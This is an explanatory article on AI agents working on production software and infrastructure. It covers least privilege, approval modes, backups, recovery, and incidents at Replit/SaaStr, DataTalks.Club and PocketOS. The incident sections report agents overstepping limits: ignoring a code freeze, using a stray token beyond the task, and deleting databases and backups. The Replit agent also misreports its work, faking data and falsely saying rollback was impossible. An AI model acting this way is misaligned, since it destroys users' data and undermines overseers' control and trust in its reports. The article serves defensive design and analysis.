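# AI agents operating production software, cloud and physical infrastructure

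## How permissions and rollback limit what an agent can damage

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as database commands or calls to a cloud provider. Some agents only edit files on a developer's computer, where a bad change does no harm until somebody runs it. Others work directly on production, the live system and data that customers depend on, where a mistake takes effect at once. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the production database of an application that the founder of SaaStr was building. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) recounts this incident and others. The damage from such a mistake depends heavily on what the agent had permission to change and what its operators can restore.

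Engineers normally try out changes on staging, a copy of the system for testing. Staging and production may differ only by a name or a connection setting, so they are easy to confuse. Kaya and colleagues ran small AI models as agents on nine database systems, each holding the data of an invented shop. On one of them, Valkey, 57 trials ended in permanent data loss. In 23 of those, the agent emptied production with a command meant for staging. The production data was in database 0, where every connection to Valkey starts.

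What an agent can do to either copy depends on its credentials. These are the passwords, keys or tokens that prove its identity to a system and so determine what it is allowed to do. An agent's permission scope is everything its credentials allow it to read, change or delete, regardless of its instructions. This is often more than its list of tools suggests. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, explains that an agent without permission to delete a stored copy of the data may still be able to do so indirectly, by assuming an administrator's role, editing the access policy, or retrieving an administrator's token that somebody left within its reach.

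The standard remedy is least privilege, giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. Phones work roughly this way, since an app has to declare the permissions it needs and the user has to grant them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) proposes the same for agents, so that a weather function could not open private email. Current agent programs don't yet restrict permissions this finely. The paper's example, IronClaw, has four coarse permissions.

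Least privilege matters most where one command can affect many resources. With infrastructure as code, engineers describe servers, networks and databases in text files, and a tool uses those files to build them and can also destroy them. An engineer who once had to delete forty machines one by one can now delete them all with a single command, and so can an agent with that engineer's credentials.

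### Four levels of authority

Suppose a new release of a shop's website starts to fail. An agent with read-only authority inspects the logs, compares the running version with the expected one and reports what it finds. An agent that may also propose changes drafts one, such as returning the payment service to last week's version, but has no credentials to apply it. An agent that may act with approval applies the change itself once a person agrees. An agent with authority to act alone applies it without asking anyone.

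The approval mode sets which actions an agent may take alone and which need a person's consent. One agent can have several approval levels at once. For example, it may restart a server alone but have to ask before deleting anything.

Most systems in the research literature have limited permissions. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) identified 13 evaluated systems that use language models to help run networks and IT services. Eight could only read and diagnose, while the other five could propose changes or carry out limited ones. None of the evaluations covered the full process of proposing a change, checking it independently, executing it, and rolling it back if it went wrong, which means returning the system to an earlier state. The public evidence is therefore thinnest for agents with the most authority. Companies do not publish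 everything they run, so these figures are weak evidence of commercial practice.

Read-only access still carries risk because, as Jarmak notes, an agent can disclose in its output anything it can read. But an agent that can read too little makes decisions on incomplete information. Jarmak proposes designing read and write access separately, so that the agent can read enough logs and settings to diagnose a fault, while each write permission covers one named operation on one target and expires after use.

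Approval is a useful safeguard only if the reviewer pays attention. Bilal and colleagues propose showing the reviewer the exact change, the checks it has passed, a plan for staged release and the conditions that trigger a rollback. In practice, reviewers may see a stream of nearly identical requests, which Jarmak warns trains people to approve by reflex. Others turn the requests off. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers on one team who did so because the interruptions slowed them down. Their working environments held credentials that reached production databases, and during ordinary debugging two of the agents issued DROP TABLE, which deletes a whole table, against production. Both targets were scratch tables that the developers meant to rebuild, and the company lost nothing, but no control in place could distinguish a scratch table from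 a critical one before the command ran. The case is anonymous and its records are confidential, so outsiders cannot verify it, and it does not show how common this arrangement is.

### Why an instruction is not a permission

Including "Do not touch the production database" in a prompt may well make the model less likely to attempt a deletion. If the model attempts one anyway, the instruction has no effect on what happens, because the database checks the credential and has no access to the prompt. Jarmak writes that "Authority, not instruction, defines blast radius", where the blast radius is everything that one mistake can reach before the agent needs fresh authorisation.

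The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, gives the example of a company that grants an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. Somebody outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. A credential without write access to the logs would have prevented the deletion, whereas an agent with only a prompt rule against deleting logs might still have followed the request.

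Permissions can be enforced at several levels of a system, some more reliably than others. Anthropic states in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that the program enforces permission rules and the model does not. An operator can write rules that allow an action, require approval first, or deny it, and a denial overrides any narrower rule that would allow the same action. However, many of these rules match the text of a command, and the same command can be written in many ways. A rule against "git push", which sends code to a shared repository, misses the equivalent "git -C . push". Anthropic therefore warns that such a rule is not a security boundary. For stronger protection, operators can use a sandbox, a closed-off environment in which the operating system's kernel enforces the limit regardless of what the command does, as the University of Vermont explains to its users.

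Slides from UT Austin reduce the problem to two questions, what the agent can touch and when it must ask. An approval mode settles only the second. If a tired reviewer approves the wrong request, the agent can still do everything its credential allows. Jarmak recommends testing the boundary by trying the forbidden write with the agent's ordinary credential, which the system should refuse. The tester then tries the permitted write with the temporary credential, which should work while neighbouring destructive actions still fail.

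### What operators can restore

Permissions will not stop every mistake, and recovery then depends on having kept the data. A snapshot is a stored copy of a disk or database at one moment. A backup is a copy kept for recovery, ideally in a place where a failure of the original cannot affect it. Soft deletion marks data as deleted but keeps it for a set period so that an operator can restore it.

Default settings greatly affect how much damage can be undone. The database system Apache Cassandra takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table. In the experiment by Kaya and colleagues, those snapshots undid every such loss, and no protected data stayed lost in 432 trials with default settings. On Valkey, agents permanently destroyed original records in 11% of trials. The researchers restored the Cassandra data seconds after each mistake, sooner than most companies would notice one. They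 also used a script to make 22 standard mistakes on four other database systems, after setting up the minimum backup that each vendor documents. Restoring brought back all the protected data, but on MySQL and MariaDB it did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created.

Engineers describe a restoration by its recovery point and its recovery time. The recovery point is the moment to which they can bring the data back, and they lose anything recorded after it. If the last backup ran at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the database at 5 p.m., the company loses fifteen hours of orders. The recovery time is how long restoring takes. If the company restores two terabytes at 500 gigabytes an hour, its shop stays closed for four hours. Organisations usually set targets for both in advance. NIST's *RPO*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines the recovery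 point objective as the point in time to which an organisation must recover its data after an outage. The recovery time objective is the longest acceptable downtime, according to TechTarget's *RPO vs. RTO*.

A log of changes can greatly improve the recovery point. After restoring the 2 a.m. backup, an engineer can replay the day's logged changes and stop just before the deletion. This recovers the company's orders, but the replay adds to the recovery time.

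Even in software, some actions cannot be undone. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out its user's request. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. Similarly, restoring a mail server from backup does not retract an email that the recipient has already read.

### Exposure

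Exposure is the loss that an operator should expect from an agent's wrong actions. It is the product of four factors:

exposure = wrong actions attempted × share that permissions let through × share that operators cannot restore × cost of each

In a hypothetical case, an agent takes 2,000 actions a week, or 104,000 a year, and attempts a destructive one by mistake once in every 10,000, or about 10 times a year. Permissions block nine in ten of these attempts, so about one a year gets through. Rollback succeeds 19 times in 20, so permanent loss occurs about once every 19 years. If each loss costs $200,000, the average cost is roughly $10,000 a year.

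Now let the same credential delete the backups as well, and suppose that every mistake that gets through takes the backups with it. Permanent loss comes about once a year and the exposure rises to roughly $200,000. The model has not become any worse. Even a much milder version of the overlap does considerable harm:

| Invented case | Mistakes past permissions, per year | Share that operators cannot restore | Permanent loss |
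|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's credential cannot reach the backups | 1.04 | 5% | once in 19 years |
| One mistake in ten also deletes the backups | 1.04 | 14.5% | once in 6.6 years |
| Every mistake also deletes the backups | 1.04 | 100% | about once a year |

The factors are not independent. An operator might get the figure of 19 in 20 from practice restorations done when the backups were intact. But the formula should use the success rate after mistakes that got past the permissions, and permissions broad enough to allow a mistaken deletion may also allow the backups to be deleted. Jarmak therefore wants no credential within the agent's reach to allow deleting or rewriting backups, or shortening the time the company keeps them. The agent can still check whether last night's backup succeeded.

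The share of damage that permissions let through also varies with the kind of mistake. Kaya and colleagues tested the least-privilege settings that vendors recommend, most of which forbid dropping a table but allow deleting rows, because ordinary applications need to. Those settings eliminated the loss of original records on Valkey and the message system Kafka, but left it almost unchanged on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse. Between a third and a little over half of the loss on those four came from row deletions prompted by an instruction hidden in the data. The researchers made this comparison after seeing their first results, and with small models, so the proportions may not carry over to stronger agents. But stronger agents should still be able to cause damage by mistake with the permissions their job requires.

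The formula also leaves out mistakes that operators recover from. In the first invented case, this happens about once a year, and each time the company still has downtime during the recovery and loses any data added since the recovery point. For a hospital or a bank, four hours of downtime could easily be the larger loss. The rate of one destructive mistake in 10,000 actions only illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate.

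### Why physical equipment differs

Software can be restored from a backup because its state is information, and a good copy is as useful as the original. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as valves, pumps and switches. Rolling back OT control software restores its settings but doesn't undo the physical effects. If an agent opens a valve too far and a tank overflows, an engineer can return the valve to its old setting in a second, but the spill remains. A burned-out transformer has to be repaired or replaced.

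Control engineers therefore rely on measures that act before damage occurs. An operating limit is a bound, such as a maximum flow or pressure, that the surrounding equipment enforces whatever the controller requests. Fallback means handing control to a simpler, trusted controller or to a person when an automated controller misbehaves. Unlike rollback, which returns a system to a stored earlier state, fallback takes the present state as it is and changes who or what controls the equipment from then on.

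Operating limits help ensure that operators have enough time to use a fallback. In another invented example, an agent sets the inflow to a tank too high, and the water, which is one metre below the rim, rises by 10 centimetres a minute. The operators have ten minutes before the tank overflows. If they need two minutes to recognise the problem, three to take over and one to close the inlet, they finish with four minutes to spare. Without a limit on the inflow, the agent might set it five times as high, and the tank would overflow after two minutes, before the operators could close the inlet.

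For equipment, then, the third factor in the exposure formula becomes the share of wrong actions that fallback does not catch in time. Like backups, it can depend on the other factors. A fallback controller that reads the same level sensor as the agent will fail along with the agent when the sensor sticks. Operating limits have a similar weakness if software checks them against measurements. Bilal and colleagues point out that any automatic check, even a sound one, guarantees only the properties its designers modelled and does not protect against stale readings or a valve that fails to close when commanded.

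## The Replit agent that deleted SaaStr's database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, spent about nine days "vibe coding" an application, which means he told an AI agent what he wanted and left the code to it. SaaStr runs an online community and events for people who start software companies, and the application was a front end for a database of business contacts. The agent came with Replit, a platform on which customers write, host and publish software in a web browser. It deleted the live database despite Lemkin's ban on changes, then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. Replit's ordinary rollback feature restored it.

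The public record consists mostly of Lemkin's posts on X, his screenshots of the agent's messages and a few statements by Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive. The technology news site The Stack pointed out that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

### The nine days

The first days went well. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes a blog post of 12 July in which Lemkin wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours. By the seventh day he had been charged $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan and did not mind. On the eighth he complained that the agent was hiding bugs with fake data and fake reports, and that it had misreported a unit test, a small automatic check that one piece of code works. He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, but the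 agent kept changing it.

On 18 July Lemkin announced that the agent had deleted the production database after the previous day's work, according to posts reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025). The Register dates the same events about a day later. Lemkin seems to have found the loss when he came back to the project, since he threatened "hell to pay" in one post if Replit had deleted his database since his last session. In its messages, the agent put the loss at records for 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies. Lemkin's company, SaaStr, repeated those figures in *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*.

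The agent admitted running "npm run db:push" without asking, the only command that LatestLY names. In projects that use Drizzle, a database toolkit, this command directly changes a database's structure to match the code. Documentation on Mintlify for another Drizzle project recommends it only for development, because it leaves no versioned record of the change. Such a command can destroy data even though it does not mention deletion. Replit now uses Drizzle when customers publish an app, and warns them that they will lose a table's data if they rename the table without confirming the rename. It is unclear whether SaaStr's records were lost this way.

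Several reports add that the agent invented about 4,000 users, and some treat this as part of a cover-up. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) describes fabricated user data as an attempt to hide the deletion. The Register lists the 4,000 fictional people among "other errors" that Lemkin described in a LinkedIn video, and gives no date for them. Lemkin began complaining about fake data before the deletion, so the invented records were probably a separate, earlier fault. In the same video, he said he had told the agent eleven times in capital letters "not to do this". The Register reports this remark after mentioning the fictional people, but SaaStr's account connects the eleven warnings to the code freeze.

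### One database for development and live data

Replit apps at the time used a single database for both development and live customer data, as Replit acknowledged in an announcement excerpted in PulseAugur's *Replit AI*. An agent that builds an application has to create tables, change them and fill them with test records, so it needs a credential with write access. With only one database, that credential also covered the live contacts. Masad said that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database". SaaStr wrote that it never thought the preview and development databases would be the same one.

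Using one database for both testing and the live application was simpler for beginners, because any change to its structure reached the live application at once and nobody had to carry it across from a test copy. Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a summary of a post by a Replit engineer, gives this simplicity as the shared database's benefit and trouble at deployment as its drawback.

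Lemkin's freeze was only a written instruction, "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", which did not change the agent's credential. Replit had no setting to suspend the agent's write access during a freeze. Lemkin tried another freeze after recovering his data. In a post that The Register dates to 20 July, he wrote that apps like Replit had no way to enforce one. He added that the agent had broken the new freeze seconds after he posted.

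Replit had already restricted the agent in another way. Plushcap's *Safe Vibe Coding* summarises an earlier Replit post announcing an operating-system-level sandbox to stop the agent from erasing key files. Such a sandbox protects files on the machine where the agent runs, but not rows in a database that the agent reaches with a working password.

### How the rollback worked

Two months before the deletion, Replit had launched App History, a timeline of saved versions called checkpoints. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), written for Neon, the company that supplied Replit's databases, explains how it works. Each checkpoint links the code, the contents of the database and the agent's memory of the project at one moment. The code is saved in git, the standard program for tracking changes to files. Neon keeps a history of every change to the data, typically for up to seven days. It uses copy-on-write,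 which puts new data in a new place in storage and leaves the old version where it was. Neon can therefore restore an earlier state almost instantly by pointing to the older data instead of copying it.

When a user asks for a rollback, Replit requests a Neon branch, a second version of the database as it stood at the checkpoint. It then loads the code from the same checkpoint and replaces the current database with the branch. Users can first open a preview, which runs the old version of the application on the branch without changing the live data.

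A system like this records a command that empties tables as one more change in its history, which is probably why the earlier versions survived. In terms of the exposure formula, the agent's permissions allowed the mistake, but the share of deleted data that operators could not restore was close to zero. In other incidents, the deletion also destroyed the backups.

Accounts differ on who restored the data. Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered it manually, while HackerNoon's *AI Coding Assistants Learn Some Manners with Read-Only Mode* credits Replit. Lemkin wrote only that "the rollback did work" in his post of 18 July.

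### The false report about recovery

The agent had earlier told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, because Replit's rollback did not cover databases and the agent had destroyed all the versions. Both statements were wrong. According to Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, a rollback reverses "any database changes". Masad said the agent had no access to the proper internal documentation. That would explain the error without any intent to deceive, since a language model can give a fluent and definite answer even when it lacks the relevant facts.

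The false report that no rollback existed was a separate harm from the deletion. A rollback loses some recent work and time, but a user who believes it is impossible may start rebuilding by hand, and a later rollback would also discard every record added since the deletion. After roughly seven days, or about 24 July for a deletion on 17 July, the history at Neon would expire and the data would be permanently lost.

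SaaStr wrote that the claim "nearly prevented data recovery", and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures involving AI, records that it delayed recovery. Lemkin posted about the deletion and the successful rollback on the same day, so the delay was short. He later told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement from an agent instead of relying on it.

The agent's account of why it deleted the data deserves the same caution. Many headlines repeated its statement that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes that statement and the agent's rating of the catastrophe as 95 out of 100. A language model generates such an answer from the conversation so far, and Lemkin's questions supplied much of the material. He asked whether it had deleted the entire database "without permission during a code and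 action freeze", and the reply repeated the phrase almost word for word. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although the project was about nine days old. The phrase might fit the contact records if SaaStr had collected them over a longer time.

None of this is evidence of a motive, or even firm evidence of the order of events. The agent said it ran the command after some database queries came back empty. If they did, the records may already have been missing, or the queries may have been faulty. A confession written on request can't settle which, though a log of the commands and their results could. Masad promised a refund and a postmortem to establish exactly what happened, NDTV reported.

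### A defective product or a careless user

Masad took responsibility, calling the deletion "unacceptable" and something that "should never be possible". It can reasonably be treated as a product defect, because software companies ordinarily keep development separate from production. Replit advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" and promoted its tools with the story of a manager with no coding skills, so it could hardly expect customers to ask which database a preview was using.

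The Stack was much less sympathetic to Lemkin. It called the application a quickly built pet project, said "production" was a grand word for it, and suggested that he should have read the manual before believing the agent. His own posts partly support this criticism. On 18 July he wrote that the agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes", yet he still left the contact records where it could change them. A ZDNET column, reprinted as JikGuard's *Bad vibes*, expresses doubt that vibe-coding programs will ever be ready for serious commercial use by people who cannot program.

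The two readings explain different parts of the incident. The shared database explains the deletion, which a more careful user of the standard setup could have avoided only by keeping real data out of the application. Misplaced trust explains why Lemkin at first accepted afterwards that the data was gone. The product was partly to blame for that too, because a customer would naturally ask the agent about recovery.

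### What Replit changed

Replit introduced separate databases on Monday 21 July, after the incident, according to HackerNoon. Plushcap's *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases* notes that Replit at first offered them as a trial version for new apps only. On 1 August, Replit (2025) announced in its changelog that the agent could now consult the company's full documentation, a change that addressed the false report about rollback. It also announced a new display that made the two kinds of database easier to tell apart.

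Existing apps had to wait to be migrated. In a forum thread titled *Development Database?*, a customer noticed that a database full of live user data was now labelled "Development". Some older apps that began as copies of other apps kept sharing a development database with the original until Replit shut those databases down on 8 June 2026. The separation also annoyed some customers. In another thread, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one asked how to go back to the old setup, and a reply suggested giving the published app the address and password of the development database. Live data and development work would then share one database again, as they did in July 2025.

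Replit also introduced Plan Mode, in which a user can discuss ideas and outline tasks with the agent without changing the code. SaaStr welcomed the idea but doubted that it was a real code freeze. A user has to leave the mode to get any work done, and the agent can then change the code again.

The stronger protection is the limit on the agent's permissions. Replit's *Development and production*, part of its current documentation, states that the agent cannot modify the production database and can read live data only through a replica, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. Changes to the structure of the development database reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit then flags any change that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy of production, and applies the changes after the user approves them. Data could still be lost if a user approves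 a harmful change without reading the warning. The published app, whose code the agent wrote, can also write to the live data, so a bug in it could delete some of that data.

Replit now restores the development and production databases separately. Its *Data recovery* explains that a checkpoint rollback restores the code and the development database together, but not the production database. For production, customers use point-in-time recovery, which by default can return the database to any second within the past seven days. Someone in Lemkin's position today would have to restore the production data first, then roll the code back to the matching checkpoint and publish again. After choosing a restore point, the user can go back further but not forward.

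Customers can shorten the recovery window to six hours or switch it off. Some plans also offer daily backups, but Replit skips them once a database has been unused for 24 hours and archived. Customers with neither a recovery window nor backups still have seven days to ask Replit to recover a production database removed by mistake, but this doesn't cover rows deleted from within a database.

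## Deletions that reached the backups at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS

Replit could undo the deletion at SaaStr because the agent's command left the older versions of the data intact. In 2026, AI agents at two small organisations, DataTalks.Club in February and PocketOS in April, deleted production databases along with their backups. Both organisations eventually got their data back, but only because their cloud providers still held copies that the customers could not see.

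### The Terraform state file at DataTalks.Club

DataTalks.Club is an online community that runs free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, hosts the course platform on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He described the deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a post in his newsletter, alexeyondata. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

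Grigorev manages the platform with Terraform, an infrastructure-as-code tool that he also teaches. Terraform records what it has created in a state file, which links each entry in the engineer's text files to a real server, network or database at the cloud provider. The command "terraform plan" lists the changes needed to make the real resources match the text files, and "terraform apply" makes those changes. "terraform destroy" deletes every resource listed in the state file, so if someone replaces a file that lists three test servers with the one for production, the command deletes the production resources instead.

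On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a second website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. The agent advised him to keep it separate from the DataTalks.Club infrastructure, but he overruled it because sharing a private network would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also just changed computers, and the Terraform state file was still on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing platform and planned to build all of it again. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said the plan listed about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. He was running the agent in a mode that skips permission requests, so it started applying the plan before he could object. It had already created some duplicate resources when he stopped it.

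Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates, using AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile he fetched an archive of the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it, so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, and Grigorev did not notice that the production state file had replaced the new one. The agent then proposed "terraform destroy" as simpler than deleting resources one at a time. Grigorev thought this was sensible and let it run the command, which deleted the live platform's database, private network, servers and load balancers.

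Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a setup mistake on the new laptop, which caused the automation to misjudge what was safe to delete. That mistake explains the duplicate resources but not the loss of production. While the old state file was missing, "terraform destroy" could have deleted only what Terraform had just created. It could delete production only once the old state file, which correctly recorded those resources, was in place. The command looked the same in both cases, so a reviewer could have spotted the danger only by reading the list of resources to be deleted. Terraform normally prints that list and waits for a "yes", but Grigorev's timeline mentions automatic approval.

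### Why the snapshots disappeared

Grigorev was calm at first, because AWS backed up the database at 2 a.m. every night. The AWS event log showed the latest backup, but he could not open it. When a customer deletes a database, Amazon's managed database service also deletes its automated backups unless the customer chooses to keep them. AWS support told him that the deletion request had included the backups. Terraform can keep the automated backups or take a final snapshot before it deletes an AWS database, and either setting would have left him a copy.

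Grigorev could not report a technical fault under his support plan, so around midnight he upgraded, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support replied in 40 minutes and found a snapshot on Amazon's side that did not appear in his account. Amazon's engineers took most of the next day to make it available to him. Grigorev said the wait was exactly 24 hours, although his timeline puts the deletion at about 11 p.m. and the full restoration at about 10 p.m. the next day. One table in the recovered database had 1,943,200 rows. If the snapshot was the 2 a.m. backup, it would have lacked about 21 hours of submissions, but he wrote that AWS had restored everything.

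If AWS had found nothing, he thought he might have worked out a recovery plan for the course running at the time, but the records of older courses would have been lost for good.

"This incident was my fault," Grigorev wrote, and he told Rootly he does not blame Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* also attributes the incident to improper supervision. This perhaps understates the agent's role. It overwrote a state file without pointing this out, then proposed a command whose effect depended on that file. Grigorev said he would never have unpacked the archive there by hand. But he had also removed the permission requests, and he let the last command run.

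He made several changes while he waited for AWS:

- Agents no longer run Terraform commands. Grigorev reads every plan and runs any destructive command himself.
- The state file is now in S3, Amazon's file storage service, so a new laptop uses the same record as the old one.
- Deletion protection is on in both Terraform and AWS. Someone can still switch it off, but a single "destroy" no longer suffices.
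- Extra backups go to S3, outside Terraform's control. S3 keeps earlier versions of any file that someone deletes or overwrites.
- Every night at about 3 a.m., a script builds a new database from the latest backup, checks that it answers a simple query, and stops it. This takes 20 to 30 minutes and leaves a recent copy ready to start.

The nightly restoration is unusually thorough for a project with one engineer. It would reveal a missing or unreadable backup within a day, whereas Grigorev had previously learned about his backups during an emergency.

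### One API call at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The founder, Crane, described it on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. His agent came with the code editor Cursor and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS rented its servers and storage from Railway, a cloud provider.

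The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. Crane did not explain what failed to match. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which a Railway service stores its data. It needed a credential to do this, and it found an API token, which lets programs send commands to a service, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete volumes, including those in production.

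The agent sent Railway a single request containing the command "volumeDelete" and the volume's identifier. Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds and removed both the production database and the backups, which Railway kept on the same volume. Crane quoted a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups".

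Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports instead that PocketOS gave the agent access to Railway for an infrastructure task and that the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources". Neither detail is in Crane's post, and according to Railway, too, the agent found the token on the user's machine. PocketOS would deserve more blame if it had handed over the credential and asked for a clean-up, because such a request involves deleting things.

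When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. It also listed the rules it had broken. Like the Replit agent's confession, this explanation is poor evidence of why the agent acted. The deletion request is much better evidence, and Railway published the same request.

### Thirty hours or two days

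The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had joined within those three months had no accounts in the restored database, though the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

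PocketOS's recent data was missing for about two days, but the company was not offline for all of that time, since its customers were already working from the old backup when Crane wrote his post. Many reports describe a 30-hour outage. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, wrote for ABC News that the agent threw the business into chaos for 30 hours. That figure was the time that had passed when Crane wrote his post, and Railway still could not tell him then whether recovery was possible. He announced the recovery on Sunday 26 April according to Leib, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* shows the announcement dated 27 April. A difference in time zones would explain this.

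Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Crane agreed and praised him. The 30 minutes and the two days can both be right, because Crane spent almost all of the two days waiting for someone at Railway who could find and restore the data. He had contacted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion. In his post, Crane quotes a reply from Cooper that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", then complains that Cooper had not responded publicly.

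In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, its employee Abdelwahab wrote that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, in addition to any that the customer sets up. He also wrote that the deletion made the customer's backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, which suggests that some of them still existed. Neither he nor Cooper specified which copy Railway used. Crane was right that he had lost access to his backups, but wrong to conclude that only the three-month-old one remained.

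### Who could have prevented the deletion

Crane blamed Cursor and, more severely, Railway. He complained that Cursor advertised protection against destructive commands and that its agent ignored both Cursor's written rules and his own. A request for approval before the API call could have prevented the deletion, but Crane did not say whether he had set the agent to run commands without asking, so the protection may have failed or been off. A filter for well-known destructive commands could also easily have missed the agent's command, which used curl, a general-purpose program for sending web requests. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time of the recovery, and ABC News had asked both for comment.

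Crane complained that Railway's API deleted a production volume without confirmation, that Railway stored the backups with the data, and that every token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab disputed only the last claim. Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but PocketOS had used the broadest kind, which covers a whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. A token limited to the staging environment should not have been able to delete a production volume. However, none of the tokens he listed was limited to managing domains, so Crane's complaint about tokens was partly justified.

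Cooper attributed the deletion to a "rogue customer AI" that used a full-permission token to call an old part of the API, which lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions. This understates how much Railway knew. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had two volumes that conflicted over the same place in the file system, deleted the wrong one with the same command, and lost a production database. The customer asked for help in a forum thread (antjanlaban, in *Postgress volume lost*) that mentions no AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the dashboard.

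That reply is hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's statement that every customer has disaster backups. Perhaps no usable copy existed in that case, or nobody looked for one. The thread ended without a recovery. Crane's post, by contrast, drew more than 6.8 million views.

PocketOS could have prevented the loss too. Crane wrote that he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do. That is a fair defence of storing the token, but not of relying on those backups, because the documentation he quoted warned that deleting the volume would delete them. A nightly copy held with another provider would have reduced the loss from three months of data to a day at most, whatever caused the deletion.

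### Delayed deletion by the provider

Railway changed the API within days. A volume that someone deletes through it now stays recoverable for 48 hours, as was already the case in the dashboard, and Railway also delays deleting the backups. A member of staff confirmed the new grace period in a thread started by sungkhum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*

Crane had instead asked for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of his suggestions was typing the volume's name, but an agent can supply a name as easily as an identifier. A text message or email to a person would work if the agent could not read it. However, companies also use Railway's API in unattended scripts, and a compulsory confirmation would stop these scripts until somebody answered. Delayed deletion lets them continue. It is the better default because it also protects customers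 who choose the wrong token or set no approval mode.

The 48-hour delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a little-used database at 6 p.m. on Friday and the staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed. Railway reduces this risk by emailing the customer a restoration link. The delay applies only when the volume itself is deleted, so it does not help if an agent connects to the database and deletes its tables or rows.

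Soft deletion can also be confusing. In a later thread, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reported that Railway's deletion commands returned success but had no effect. The volumes were still listed because they were in their 48-hour soft-deletion period, and the customer kept repeating the command. An agent could misread the list in the same way and try a more forceful method. Providers can avoid this by clearly marking these volumes as awaiting deletion.

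### Two later reports

A similar report appeared in July 2026 about a much newer model, Claude Opus 5. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, the model mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data. Antipov presented the incident as a lesson in the danger of unlimited permissions. This second-hand account of one developer's experience is weaker evidence than Grigorev's post or the matching accounts from Crane and Railway. If accurate, it suggests that better models do not remove the risk of confusing staging with production.

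The evidence that an AI agent was responsible is even weaker in the October case. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. According to TechRadar's summary of the Aftonbladet report, *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*, several hundred days of work were lost.

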